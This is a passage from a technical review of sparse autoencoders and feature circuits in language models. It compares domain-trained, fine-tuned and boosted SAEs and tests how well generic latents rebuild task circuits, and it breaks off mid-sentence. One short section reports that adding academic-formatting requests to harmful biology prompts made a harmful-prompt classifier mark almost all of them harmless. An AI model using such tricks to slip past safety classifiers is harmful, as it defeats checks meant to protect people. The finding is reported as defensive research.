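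O'Neill and colleagues chose the uniform format so that the SAEs would need fewer latents for the structure of the text. This is reasonable, but it gives an SAE trained on that format an advantage over Gemma Scope. They also don't describe a held-out test set. The medical latents they list show that the SAEs learned some medical content, but not how much of the gain comes from it. It would help to test both kinds of SAE on medical text in another format, such as clinical notes, and to train an SAE on non-medical exam questions in the same format.

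Domain training may also matter less for broad concepts than for specific ones. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) reports that a newly trained dictionary recovered the same directions for broad clinical categories as an existing one.

O'Neill and colleagues didn't test any task circuit. They leave that to future work, along with training on about 2 billion medical tokens. They also didn't run the simple behavioural test of replacing Gemma's activations with each SAE's reconstructions and counting how many multiple-choice questions it still answers correctly. This would be much more informative than loss recovered, because the circuit of interest determines which option Gemma picks, and that single prediction barely affects loss recovered. They also say in the discussion that the medical SAEs give more precise control of the model, but they report no experiment that tests this.

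The medical SAEs provide good evidence that training on a modest amount of domain text can give better reconstruction in that domain than training on billions of general tokens. Better reconstruction doesn't establish that the SAEs contain the features used in a particular medical task, such as telling apart two diseases with similar symptoms. The paper doesn't report how the SAEs perform on general text.

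### Fine-tuning, starting again or learning the error

O'Neill and colleagues trained new SAEs from scratch, but one can also start from a generic SAE. The main options are:

1. **Fine-tuning.** Continue training the generic SAE on the domain's text, so that all of its latents can change.
2. **Training from scratch.** Ignore the generic SAE and train a new, usually smaller one on the domain's text.
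3. **Learning the error.** Freeze the generic SAE and train a small second SAE to reconstruct its error term on the domain's text, then add the two outputs together.

We'll call the small SAE in the third option an error SAE. If $\hat a_{\mathrm{gen}}$ is the generic reconstruction and $\hat e$ is the error SAE's output, the training loss and the final reconstruction are

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_a\Big[\lVert (a - \hat a_{\mathrm{gen}}) - \hat e\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f)\Big], \qquad \hat a = \hat a_{\mathrm{gen}} + \hat e$$

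where $S(f)$ is a sparsity penalty on the new latents. The generic SAE should already handle ordinary properties such as "this word is a verb", which leaves the new latents free for what it missed.

Researchers compared all three options at layer 12 of Gemma 2B, using textbooks on single subjects such as high-school biology and college mathematics. Each subject had between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The generic SAE had 16 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, and the small ones had twice as many. The main score was the share of the generic SAE's damage that each method repaired:

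$$\frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{gen}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{dom}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{gen}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{clean}}}$$

For example, the score is 75% if the normal loss is 2.0, the generic SAE raises it to 2.4, and the domain method brings it down to 2.1. Fine-tuning and training from scratch scored slightly higher than the error SAE, with the latents of both SAEs counted in the error SAE's L0.

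But the fine-tuned SAE had hardly any new latents. Its encoder barely changed, so the passages that most strongly activated each latent looked the same as before, and a person reading them would describe the latent the same way. The better reconstruction seems to have come from small adjustments to many existing latents. This is similar to what happened when Lim and colleagues refitted only a decoder to new text. The error SAE's latents were less like the generic SAE's and active much less often on OpenWebText.

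In a blind rating, two people also judged 100 random latents from the error SAE to be more specific to mathematics, on average, than 100 from the SAE trained from scratch. The results for biology were similar. Across both subjects, the raters marked 22 of the error SAE's 200 latents as particularly good, compared with 7 for the other SAE. One of these latents responded to the base case in a proof by induction. The error SAE had the worst reconstruction but found the most domain-specific latents, which is a good reason not to choose between these methods by loss alone. The comparison used only one model and didn't measure any loss of performance on general text.

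### Finding text about rare concepts

All three methods need domain text, and for a narrow subject there may be very little of it. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, use a small sample to find more in a large general collection. They then fine-tune a generic SAE on the result and call it a specialised SAE. For physics, the steps were:

1. Take a seed sample of 9,200 tokens from physics papers.
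2. Search OpenWebText for similar passages and collect 13.9 million tokens.
3. Fine-tune a 16,384-latent SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2B on these passages.
4. Test it on physics papers and on physics instructions, which have a different format.

The researchers tried several ways to find passages related to the seed. A keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the seed. Dense retrieval converts the seed and each passage into vectors and ranks passages by how similar their vectors are to the seed's, so it can find related passages that use different words. A slower method reranks the results by whether training on a passage would change the SAE in the same direction as training on the seed.

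As a control, they fine-tuned the same generic SAE on OpenWebText. The specialised SAEs damaged the model's predictions on physics papers less than this control did at a given L0, averaged over three seeds, so extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement. Dense retrieval did better than keyword search, and reranking helped only a little. Repeated passes over the seed sample improved results on physics papers but worsened them on physics instructions. The researchers suggest that the SAE had overfitted to the seed's structure or template. An SAE could overfit in the same way to medical exam questions, and more easily to a few IOI templates.

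They measured coverage by listing the ten tokens that each latent's decoder direction most promotes, then counting how many tokens from physics papers appeared on at least one list. With dense retrieval, more of the rare tokens appeared. This doesn't necessarily contradict the textbook experiment, in which fine-tuning produced almost no new latents, because a small change in a decoder direction could change its top ten tokens without changing when the latent is active. The specialised latents trained with the usual loss were also no more interpretable than the control's.

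Fine-tuning still minimises an average, so it favours the domain's common concepts. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a tilted loss:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_t = \frac{1}{t}\,\ln\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t\,\mathcal{L}_i}\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the usual SAE loss on example $i$. As $t$ approaches zero, the tilted loss approaches the ordinary average, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. If 99% of examples have a loss of 1 and the other 1% have a loss of 10, the average is 1.09, but the tilted loss is about 5.4 at $t = 1$ and nearly 10 at $t = 500$. Minimizing the tilted loss therefore puts more weight on reducing the SAE's worst errors.

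In the physics experiment, tilting gave more of the SAE's coverage to rare tokens and produced latents with more predictive descriptions. The latents were also active more broadly, which the researchers describe as better for detecting a concept but worse for controlling it precisely. At an L0 of 85 to 100, tilting damaged the model's predictions about as much as ordinary fine-tuning did, but it did more damage outside that range. A tilted loss also gives heavy weight to odd or corrupted passages, because these tend to have large errors.

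### A classifier that relies on gender

Muhamed and colleagues also tried their method on a circuit that is less well understood than IOI. They trained a small classifier on activations from Pythia 70M to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. All the professors in its training set were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. To correct this, the researchers found the SAE latents that contributed most to the classifier's use of gender and removed up to 200 of them.

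The table compares generic SAEs trained on 2 billion Pile tokens with the same SAEs after fine-tuning on 8 million more, retrieved from the Pile using only five biographies. Accuracy is measured on a balanced test set, and "worst group" is the lowest accuracy among male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

| SAEs | Profession | Worst group | Worst group after retraining the classifier |
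|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 88.5% | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 90.2% | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| Generic, cut to an eighth of its width | 80.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut to an eighth of its width | 89.6% | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Fine-tuning raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 points, but its advantage shrank to half a point when the researchers retrained the classifier after removing the latents. The generic SAEs had apparently isolated gender well enough for that purpose. The gap is much larger for the narrow SAEs, which keep only the first eighth of a trained dictionary. This isn't a fair test of domain text, because cutting the dictionary down breaks it, and fine-tuning on almost any text would probably repair some of the damage.

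The specialised SAEs also had more active latents on this task, 908 compared with 602. The full-width generic SAEs had no extra training on general text to match the fine-tuning. The task may also be too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that latents for specific tokens would be enough to succeed. If so, removing latents for words such as "she" and "his" could work even if the SAE had no general representation of gender.

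### Boosting with a second SAE

*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of these methods and the one that best measures how much they worsen results on general text. It uses "boosting" to mean adding an error SAE. The generic SAE was trained on educational web pages for layer 24 of Qwen-2.5-7B, with 50 active latents. Chemistry, Russian text and United Nations debates each got a separate error SAE with 1,024 latents, of which five are active on average, trained on 1 billion tokens.

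The error SAE has no decoder bias, so it outputs zero when none of its latents is active, which should limit the damage on other text. The researchers compared boosting with three alternatives. The first adds 1,024 new latents to the generic dictionary and trains only those. The second, stitching, fine-tunes the whole dictionary and then copies the 1,024 latents that changed most into the original. The third is ordinary fine-tuning.

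Each cell below gives explained variance on the domain, then on general text:

| Method | Chemistry | Russian | UN debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic SAE | 57.1%, 71.9% | 45.5%, 71.9% | 69.3%, 71.9% |
| Boosting | 71.6%, 71.9% | 72.5%, 71.9% | 77.4%, 71.9% |
| Adding new latents | 72.6%, 71.4% | 74.1%, 70.8% | 77.4%, 71.6% |
| Stitching | 59.0%, 71.5% | 50.5%, 70.2% | 70.3%, 71.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 83.7%, 44.8% | 82.9%, 51.7% | 85.0%, 51.5% |

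Fine-tuning performed by far the best on the domains but the worst on general text, where it lost 20 to 27 points despite using 66 to 95 active latents instead of 50. Boosting achieved 52% to 72% of fine-tuning's gain on the domains with almost no loss elsewhere. Adding new latents directly did about as well as boosting or slightly better on the domains, but it had a higher L0 and lost slightly more on general text. Boosting therefore seems to have a modest advantage over this simpler method.

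Fine-tuning changed these SAEs much more than it changed the one in the textbook experiment, probably because the researchers used at least 100 times as much domain text. Fine-tuning on a small amount of text may leave the dictionary nearly unchanged, while fine-tuning on a lot can overwrite much of what the SAE had learned.

Boosting also reduced the damage to the model's predictions. The loss with the SAE's reconstruction in place fell from 0.935 to 0.767 on chemistry and from 4.716 to 2.060 on Russian. The researchers don't give the model's normal loss on these texts, so we can't tell how much damage remains. For a public SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, the Russian loss fell only from 2.538 to 2.411. The large gain on Qwen therefore reflects how badly its generic SAE handled Russian as much as how well boosting works.

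The new latents seemed to be about the domain. For example, one for oxygen in chemistry had no close counterpart in the generic SAE, where the most similar latents were about numerical thresholds, people's names and risk. Automatic descriptions of the chemistry latents scored 0.75 on average, compared with 0.67 for a sample of generic latents. But the researchers tested the chemistry latents on chemistry text and the generic latents on general web text, which may partly explain the difference in scores.

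An error SAE can also learn leftover parts of features the generic SAE already has. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* that a classifier using only the error term detected harmful biology prompts about as well as one using latents or raw activations. They suggest that shrinkage may leave a small part of each learned feature in the error. If so, an error SAE could use some of its latents to correct old ones, and a feature in a circuit would then consist of one latent from each SAE. This may not be a large problem, since Koriagin and colleagues found that boosted latents were less similar to the generic ones than latents from the other methods were.

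The amount of data could be a bigger obstacle for narrow tasks. Error SAEs trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could reduce explained variance on general text by up to 31%, and the harm became negligible only after about 200 million tokens of training. Few tasks have that much varied text. One could leave the error SAE out on other text, but that requires knowing in advance where the task occurs.

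### Training on the model's own output

Cho and colleagues designed FaithfulSAE to avoid text that the model doesn't represent well, rather than to add coverage of a domain. They give the model only the start-of-text token, let it generate about 100 million tokens, and train a TopK SAE on the activations. They argue that text unlike the model's own training data can lead an SAE to learn properties of the dataset that the model doesn't represent.

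Their stability results support this only partly, since generated text beat instruction collections but usually not web text. The source of the generated text also mattered. On Pythia 2.8B, the proportion of latents two SAEs shared fell from 29% to 23% when the text came from Pythia 1.4B instead.

The gains on other measures were small. In one test, the researchers trained classifiers on SAE reconstructions for three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, doing the same for business reviews, and deciding whether a sentence is grammatical. Across six models, FaithfulSAE beat SAEs trained on FineWeb and the Pile in 12 of 18 comparisons. But 11 of those wins were by less than one percentage point, and its largest loss was nearly seven points. Average accuracy over all 18 was 81.0% for FaithfulSAE, 80.9% for FineWeb and 80.8% for the Pile.

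Cho and colleagues also counted "fake features", latents that are active on more than 10% of random token sequences. FaithfulSAE had the fewest on five of seven models. But these latents made up at most 0.6% of any dictionary, and the counts for different training texts differed by at most about 20.

Training SAEs on generated text did not clearly worsen their performance on general text. Their reconstruction across five collections was more consistent than that of SAEs trained on FineWeb and about as consistent as that of SAEs trained on the Pile. But the method does little for a rare task, because a model writing freely will seldom produce sentences that use, for example, the IOI circuit. The generated text can also lack variety; Gemma 2B's opening tokens covered only 0.4% of the vocabulary. Starting the generation from task-related prompts might help, but would again require choosing the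 domain in advance.

### One wide SAE on mixed text

Another option is to add more domain text to the training mix of a single generic SAE. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), researchers found few latents specific to biological weapons in an SAE with 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet. They then added synthetic text on the subject to the training mix. Before the change, the most relevant latents were about resources for making dangerous or illegal items in general. Afterwards, the latent most useful for predicting harmful prompts responded to text about modifying pathogens. The researchers present this result as preliminary and don't report how many new latents appeared or whether the SAE got worse on other subjects.

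The SAE's training text changed here while the model's stayed the same, so the SAE's text appears to have an effect of its own. Templeton and colleagues couldn't establish this.

Templeton and colleagues' rule of thumb gives a rough estimate of how much mixing could help. Suppose a concept occurs once in 100 million web tokens, and only in a domain that makes up 0.1% of the web. By their rule, a generic SAE needs roughly 100 million live latents to have an even chance of learning it. Raising the domain's share of the training data to 10% makes the concept 100 times as common, so about 1 million latents would give the same chance. Concepts outside the domain become only about 10% rarer.

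Mixing works less well with many domains. If 50 domains of the same original size each get 1% of the mix, their concepts become 10 times as common instead of 100, and the rest of the text falls to about half its usual share. Mixing therefore suits a moderate number of domains, but it can't make every narrow task's concepts as common as they are in a task SAE's training data.

Bricken and colleagues used sparse autoencoder latents to classify harmful biology prompts. Oversampling biology text in the autoencoder's training data improved the classifier on every test set except the one written by humans. The other test sets were all synthetic, so part of the gain may come from matching the style of synthetic text.

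### Many narrow SAEs or one wide one?

Training one narrow SAE takes less compute than training a generic one, but covering many domains can erase the difference. Most of the compute for training an SAE goes to running the language model to collect activations, so the number of tokens is a reasonable measure of it. One Gemma Scope SAE used as many tokens as 80 to 330 of O'Neill and colleagues' medical SAEs. With boosting at 1 billion tokens per domain, the same number of tokens covers only 4 to 16 domains. Each narrow SAE also needs its own text, tuning and checks for every layer and model, whereas many research groups can reuse a published generic SAE.

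Comparing tasks is much easier with one dictionary. If latent 500 is active in both the IOI circuit and a circuit for completing years, researchers can ask whether it does the same thing in each. With two narrow SAEs, they first have to match the latents, and could easily mistake variation between training runs for a difference between the tasks. An error SAE partly avoids this problem because the generic latents stay fixed. When Koriagin and colleagues used all three error SAEs at once, explained variance on each domain stayed within 1.1 points of what that domain's error SAE achieved alone, and explained variance on general text stayed at about 71%.

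Narrow training also makes it easier for an autoencoder to learn features of the dataset instead of the model. A latent may match something the model represents that is irrelevant to the task, such as the format of an exam question, or it may describe a pattern in the text that the model doesn't use at all. An interpretable description of the latent can't rule out either possibility.

Bricken and colleagues found a clear case of the first problem. One latent was active on requests for academic formatting, such as italic headings, and their classifier used it as evidence that a prompt was harmless, because that was usually true in the synthetic data. When they added such requests to 300 harmful prompts, in three versions each, the classifier labeled almost all of them harmless. The latent made this mistake visible, but SAEs didn't cause it, since classifiers trained on raw activations made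 it too.

Researchers can check for the first problem by keeping the subject and changing the format, as Muhamed and colleagues did with physics instructions. They can check for the second by editing the activations and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. Both checks matter most for task SAEs, because thousands of prompts built from a few templates have much more in common than the task.

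A small SAE added to a generic one seems the better choice for a single task that someone can already describe, provided there is enough varied text to train the small SAE. A wide SAE trained on mixed text seems more practical for comparing many tasks or looking for unexpected behaviour.

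## How much of a task circuit can be rebuilt from features learned on general text?

A generic SAE may reconstruct a task's activations badly and still contain the latents that the task depends on. One way to check is to build a circuit from generic latents and measure how much of the model's behaviour it accounts for. For subject-verb agreement in a small model, about 100 nodes account for most of the behaviour. But those nodes can include error terms, and the circuits account for much less of it without them. It is also hard to distinguish the parts of a circuit that are specific to one task from the parts that every task needs.

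### Latents and error terms as parts of the model

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) developed the usual method in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They splice SAEs into a model at many points and write each activation as its SAE reconstruction plus the error term. The sum equals the original activation, so the model's output stays the same. One can then change each latent and each error term separately, and treat both as nodes in a circuit. An error node with a large effect means that the SAE has missed something the behaviour depends on.

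To score a node, take the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", and let $m$ be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". Activation patching gives the node's indirect effect, the change in $m$ on one prompt $x$ when the node $v$ takes its value $v'$ from the other:

$$\mathrm{IE}(v) = m(x \mid v \leftarrow v') - m(x) \;\approx\; \nabla_v m \cdot (v' - v)$$

Marks and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of latents to score, so they used the gradient estimate on the right, which needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for all the latents. Venhoff and colleagues did much the same for connections between heads. Marks and colleagues found the estimate too low in the earliest layers, so they averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values, a technique called integrated gradients. They kept the nodes whose average effect exceeded a threshold, then selected the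 connections between those nodes in a similar way. In templated prompts, the same latent at two positions counts as two nodes.

They applied the method to Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The Pythia SAEs have about 33,000 latents each and were trained on about 2 billion tokens of the Pile. For Gemma, they used Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents. All the latents were therefore learned from general text.

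### Subject-verb agreement

The task is to continue a sentence with a verb that matches its subject. It has four versions:

| Structure | Example prompt | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

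Marks and colleagues tested each circuit $C$ by setting every node outside it to its mean and measuring

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node at its mean. If the full model scores 4, the mean-ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 3.3, faithfulness is $2.8/3.5 = 0.8$. For completeness, they applied the same formula to everything outside the circuit. A good circuit has a faithfulness near 1 and a completeness near 0, because the rest of the model should fail without it.

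| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in a latent circuit that explains most of the performance | About 100 | About 500 |
| Neurons needed to explain half of it | About 1,500 | About 50,000 |

These tests leave out the first third of each model because nodes there mostly respond to particular words, and the test prompts use different words from the prompts that produced the circuit. This is reasonable, but those are the layers where a generic SAE's missing features for rare words would probably do the most harm.

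The circuits are also easier to interpret than most. For agreement across a relative clause, some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the clause and its end, and others promote matching verb forms. More than 85% of the latents also appear in the circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase. But to keep the number of nodes manageable, the researchers interpreted only small circuits, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Each had a faithfulness of 0.21, which means it explained about a fifth of the behaviour.

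Subject-verb agreement should be an easy case for an SAE trained on general text. Nearly every English sentence has a subject and a verb, so latents for grammatical number lower the loss on ordinary text a lot. Far less text depends on the order of two names that appear before one of them is repeated, as in indirect object identification (IOI), so good coverage of grammar doesn't imply good coverage of IOI.

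### What happens without the error nodes

A latent node is a single number, but an error node is a vector that can carry anything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Comparing 100 nodes with 1,500 neurons is therefore unfair if some of the 100 are error nodes. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and repeat the tests with the error nodes set to their means.

Removing all the error nodes severely disrupted both models, and adding more latents couldn't restore full performance. Most of the damage came from removing the error nodes in the residual stream. Removing only those for attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

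The Pythia SAEs' scores on the Pile may explain this. Replacing one layer's residual stream with its reconstruction raises the loss by 0.24 to 0.58, compared with 0.06 to 0.15 for an MLP output and 0.01 to 0.05 for an attention output. Most of this difference doesn't show up in loss recovered, which is at least 92% for the residual stream and at least 88% for the MLP outputs.

Errors can also build up when many SAEs are used at once. If each reconstruction keeps 97% of a signal, only $0.97^{17} \approx 60\%$ is left after 17 layers (about two-thirds of the layers in Gemma-2-2B). Real losses may not multiply this way, but an SAE that does well alone may still be inadequate when used with many others.

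The completeness results are more encouraging for generic SAEs. Removing a few latents eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with every error term left in place. Removing neurons had the same effect only after hundreds were removed in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. So the error terms don't contain a second copy of the subject's number that the model can use instead.

On this task, the circuit needs both generic latents and error terms. The error terms may contain information about the subject's number, or they may just keep the activations close enough to normal for later layers to work. At least some contain the information, because an error node enters the circuit only if swapping in its value from the other prompt is likely to change the verb. Swapping all the error terms at once, while leaving the latents alone, would show how much this matters. If the model still chose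 the original verb, the error terms would mostly be keeping the activations close to normal.

### In-context learning in a larger model

In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Gemma 1 2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. They studied in-context learning, where the model has to infer the task from examples in a prompt such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →".

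Earlier work showed that averaging the residual stream at the arrows gives a "task vector", which makes the model perform the task when added to a prompt with no examples. When Kharlapenko and colleagues passed such vectors through an SAE at layer 12, more than ten latents were active on average, most of them irrelevant, and the reconstruction had noticeably less effect than the original vector. The result was poor partly because a task vector is an average of many activations and doesn't resemble any single activation the SAE was trained on.

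They then set the encoder's output aside and fitted the latent strengths $\theta$ directly:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}}\Big(\sum_j \theta_j d_j\Big) + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert_1$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}}$ is the model's loss on prompts without examples after adding the rebuilt vector. This removed about 70% of the active latents and kept most of the effect. The dictionary already had suitable directions, but the encoder hadn't selected them well, so a search that relies only on the encoder can underestimate a generic SAE's coverage. Lim and colleagues found roughly the opposite when they refitted a decoder to new text, because the latent strengths were useful but the directions were unsuitable.

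Fitting to the task's own loss could overestimate coverage, because a large dictionary may contain many combinations of latents that happen to work. But several surviving latents make sense. For example, an antonym latent is active on "and" in phrases such as "hot and cold", just before the second word. Steering the model with one latent usually improved a single task or a group of related tasks.

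To find whole circuits, the researchers grouped token positions by role, so the same latent counts as one node across all arrow tokens. They scored the model on every example after the first, because scoring only the last one gave too much weight to latents that just copy earlier text. Circuits of 500 nodes reached an average faithfulness of 0.6. These circuits cover only the last eight of the model's 18 layers, and the researchers set removed nodes to zero instead of to their means, so the score isn't strictly comparable with those for Pythia.

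The circuits contain two main groups of latents. Task-detection latents have 97% of their total activation on the answers in completed examples. Task-execution latents are active mostly on the arrows (90%) and lead the model to produce the next answer. Removing the detection latents substantially reduced the activity of the execution latents for most tasks.

Kharlapenko and colleagues also removed the most important nodes for one task until its faithfulness fell to 0.3, then tested the other tasks. This had little effect on most of them unless the two tasks were closely related, such as translation from two different languages. Generic latents can evidently distinguish between tasks, at least familiar ones such as naming opposites or translating words.

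### Latents that matter on only some prompts

A circuit chosen by average effects can leave out latents that matter a lot on particular prompts. Researchers found a clear case in Gemma-2-2B using prompts whose right answer was always "E", such as "Mirth has the first letter: M. Elephant has the first letter:". They scored the model by the logit for "E" minus the average logit for the other 25 letters, and estimated the effect of each latent in a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 5.

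Across 5,000 prompts, two latents had average effects about ten times as large as any other latent's. A very sparse circuit would probably keep these two and drop the rest. But on about 20% of the prompts, a different latent had the largest effect.

The 20% figure comes from estimated effects, and the two main latents may still have contributed on those prompts, so a two-latent circuit would not necessarily answer wrongly 20% of the time. But someone who found those two latents might count "starts with E" as covered and overlook the latents that matter most for a fifth of the words.

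The missing latents are also hard to find by their directions. Only 6% of them had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with either main latent, compared with nearly a quarter of all latents. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would pass that threshold about 22% of the time. One possible explanation is feature absorption, in which a latent for a specific word also promotes that word's first letter. The missing latents could also be backups, like the Backup Name Movers in GPT-2 Small. The experiment covers only one letter, one layer and one SAE, so the 20% figure may not apply elsewhere.

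Circuits for individual prompts can be hard to interpret in other ways. When researchers replicated the feature-circuit method on GPT-2 Small, the latent with the largest direct effect on the answer clearly matched the model's top prediction for only two of five prompts. The earlier latents feeding into those two didn't explain much. Five prompts are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that a latent can have a large estimated effect without giving a useful explanation.

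### Finding circuit heads with a task SAE

Task SAEs can also help researchers find circuits, though not by reconstructing them. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, prepared 250 IOI prompts and 250 altered ones in which a third name replaces the repeated name, leaving no right answer. They trained an SAE on only 10 of these 500 prompts and kept the rest for evaluation. The SAE had 200 latents, fewer than the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small's residual stream. The method has four steps:

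1. Average each attention head's output over all positions in the prompt.
2. Pass it through the SAE and record only the most active latent.
3. For each head, find the share of recorded latents that occur with normal prompts but never with altered ones.
4. Assign the heads with the highest shares to the circuit.

O'Neill and Bui compared the result with the circuits that earlier researchers had found for IOI and for completing years and Python documentation. Their method identified the heads at least as well as three established methods in nearly every comparison, and usually took under 15 seconds. It also found the Negative Name Movers, which other automatic methods tend to miss.

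However, this is weak evidence about feature coverage. A head scores well if its outputs differ between normal and altered prompts, even if no latent corresponds to a name or the order of the names. Averaging over positions also discards much of the information about where each signal occurs. A small task SAE can therefore find the right heads without learning the features those heads use.

### Do circuits belong to their tasks?

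In all these experiments, much of the circuit found for a task could consist of components that every task needs. Li and Subramani measured this on addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science questions. They studied two versions of Gemma 2 2B, two of Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. For each task, they used 1,000 prompts to find circuits and 200 others to test them.

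They first found a circuit $C_i$ for each prompt, made up of the 10% of nodes with the highest scores. The task's circuit $S$ contains the nodes that appear in at least half of these. Consistency is the average share of a prompt's circuit that the task's circuit covers:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

To measure specificity, they set the nodes of a circuit to zero. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after removing task $B$'s circuit, then

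$$\text{specificity gap} = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \ne A} \Delta_A^B$$

A gap of zero means removing a task's own circuit does no more harm than removing another task's circuit. The researchers scored nodes in two ways, with integrated gradients and relevance patching (RelP), which treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed when computing gradients.

| Nodes and scoring method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
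|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole heads and MLP blocks are therefore consistent but not specific, and circuits of neurons are the reverse. Li and Subramani repeated the tests with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions.

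The gap is only 0.7 points partly because these circuits are so large. In Gemma 2 2B, the integrated-gradients circuit for an addition prompt contains about 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and almost no attention heads. Removing nearly every MLP block would ruin any task, so a large gap was hardly possible. RelP circuits for the two Gemma models include more attention heads and have gaps of about 13 points, while the gaps for the other three models' RelP circuits are close to zero.

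The scoring method also affected which nodes were in a circuit more than the task did. Integrated-gradients circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, measured as shared nodes divided by all nodes in either circuit. For the same task, integrated-gradients and RelP circuits had an overlap of 0.23. A generic SAE could therefore cover a task's circuit well under one scoring method and poorly under another.

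### The same tests on SAE latents

Li and Subramani also tested generic latents in Gemma 2 2B, using one Gemma Scope SAE for the residual stream after each layer. The share of variance the SAEs left unexplained on the task prompts ranged from 6% at layer 0 to 53% at layer 22. Without the same SAEs' scores on web text, we can't tell how much of this error comes from the narrowness of the prompts.

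Like Marks and colleagues, Li and Subramani add the error term back, but they hold it at its original value while they remove latents. Any task information in the errors therefore stays in the model, so this method tests whether the latents are necessary, not whether they are sufficient.

| Nodes in Gemma 2 2B | Average reuse | Specificity gap, as a share of normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Over 90% | −0.2% |
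| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE latents | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Generic latents behave much like neurons. Their reuse is higher mostly because of addition, where it was 41% for latents and 4% for neurons. Reuse was 29% for the questions about colours, 22% for IOI, and between 2% and 5% for Boolean logic and the science questions. SAEs with four times as many latents didn't improve reuse on the three tasks where Li and Subramani tried them.

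Removing the latents in a task's own circuit eliminated all of the accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of the accuracy on the colour and science questions. Removing another task's latents eliminated 26% to 31% of the accuracy on these tasks. Although the generic SAEs leave a lot of variance unexplained, they therefore contain latents that matter much more for one task than for others.

The latent circuits were also about ten times smaller, averaging 226 latents compared with 2,242 neurons. But much of that difference comes from taking the top 10% of different totals. For neurons, it was 10% of all 239,616 in the model, or about 24,000 per prompt. For latents, it was 10% of those with a nonzero score on that prompt, or about 1,100 to 3,100. The latent circuits started out roughly 8 to 22 times smaller, so the final ratio isn't good evidence that latents describe the task more compactly.

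The IOI results show why low reuse isn't always a fault. Removing the 256 latents that recurred across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own top 10% lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely, though removing more than a thousand latents probably also does some general damage. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ between prompts.

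We should expect low reuse even from a good dictionary. A latent for "Mary" can matter only when Mary is in the prompt, so if the prompts use many names, it won't appear in as many as half of the circuits. The supervised dictionary that Makelov and colleagues built for IOI has a separate vector for each name, so it would have low reuse too. It would make more sense to count reuse by attribute, treating all the latents for the indirect object's name as one group.

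### When the missing part isn't specific to the task

A generic SAE may do worse than a medical SAE on medical questions because it poorly reconstructs a circuit that many tasks share, not because it lacks medical features. Suppose the generic SAE's reconstructions reduce a model's accuracy on medical questions from 80% to 60%, while the medical SAE's reduce it only to 75%. If the generic SAE's reconstructions also reduce accuracy on history and arithmetic questions by about 20 points, they are probably damaging something that all these tasks share, such as reading the answer options. The medical SAE may reconstruct that shared part better on medical prompts.

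One can check this by comparing how much damage the generic SAE does on several tasks, as the specificity gap does for circuits. An SAE trained on non-medical exam questions, suggested earlier as a control for format, would also help.

Two tasks can share a component without sharing features. One MLP block can represent drug names on one prompt and dates on another, along different directions. A medical SAE could then learn features specific to medicine from a block that every task uses. The results for Gemma's latents fit this account, because the latents are much more task-specific than whole components. But removing another task's latents still did about a third to a half as much damage to performance on the colour and science questions as removing their own. So some of what a generic SAE misses on a task is probably general too.

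### Neurons can give equally sparse circuits

The comparison between 100 latent nodes and 1,500 neurons made SAEs look far better than the model's own units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, show that much of this advantage came from which numbers earlier researchers had treated as neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, an MLP block with input $x$ computes

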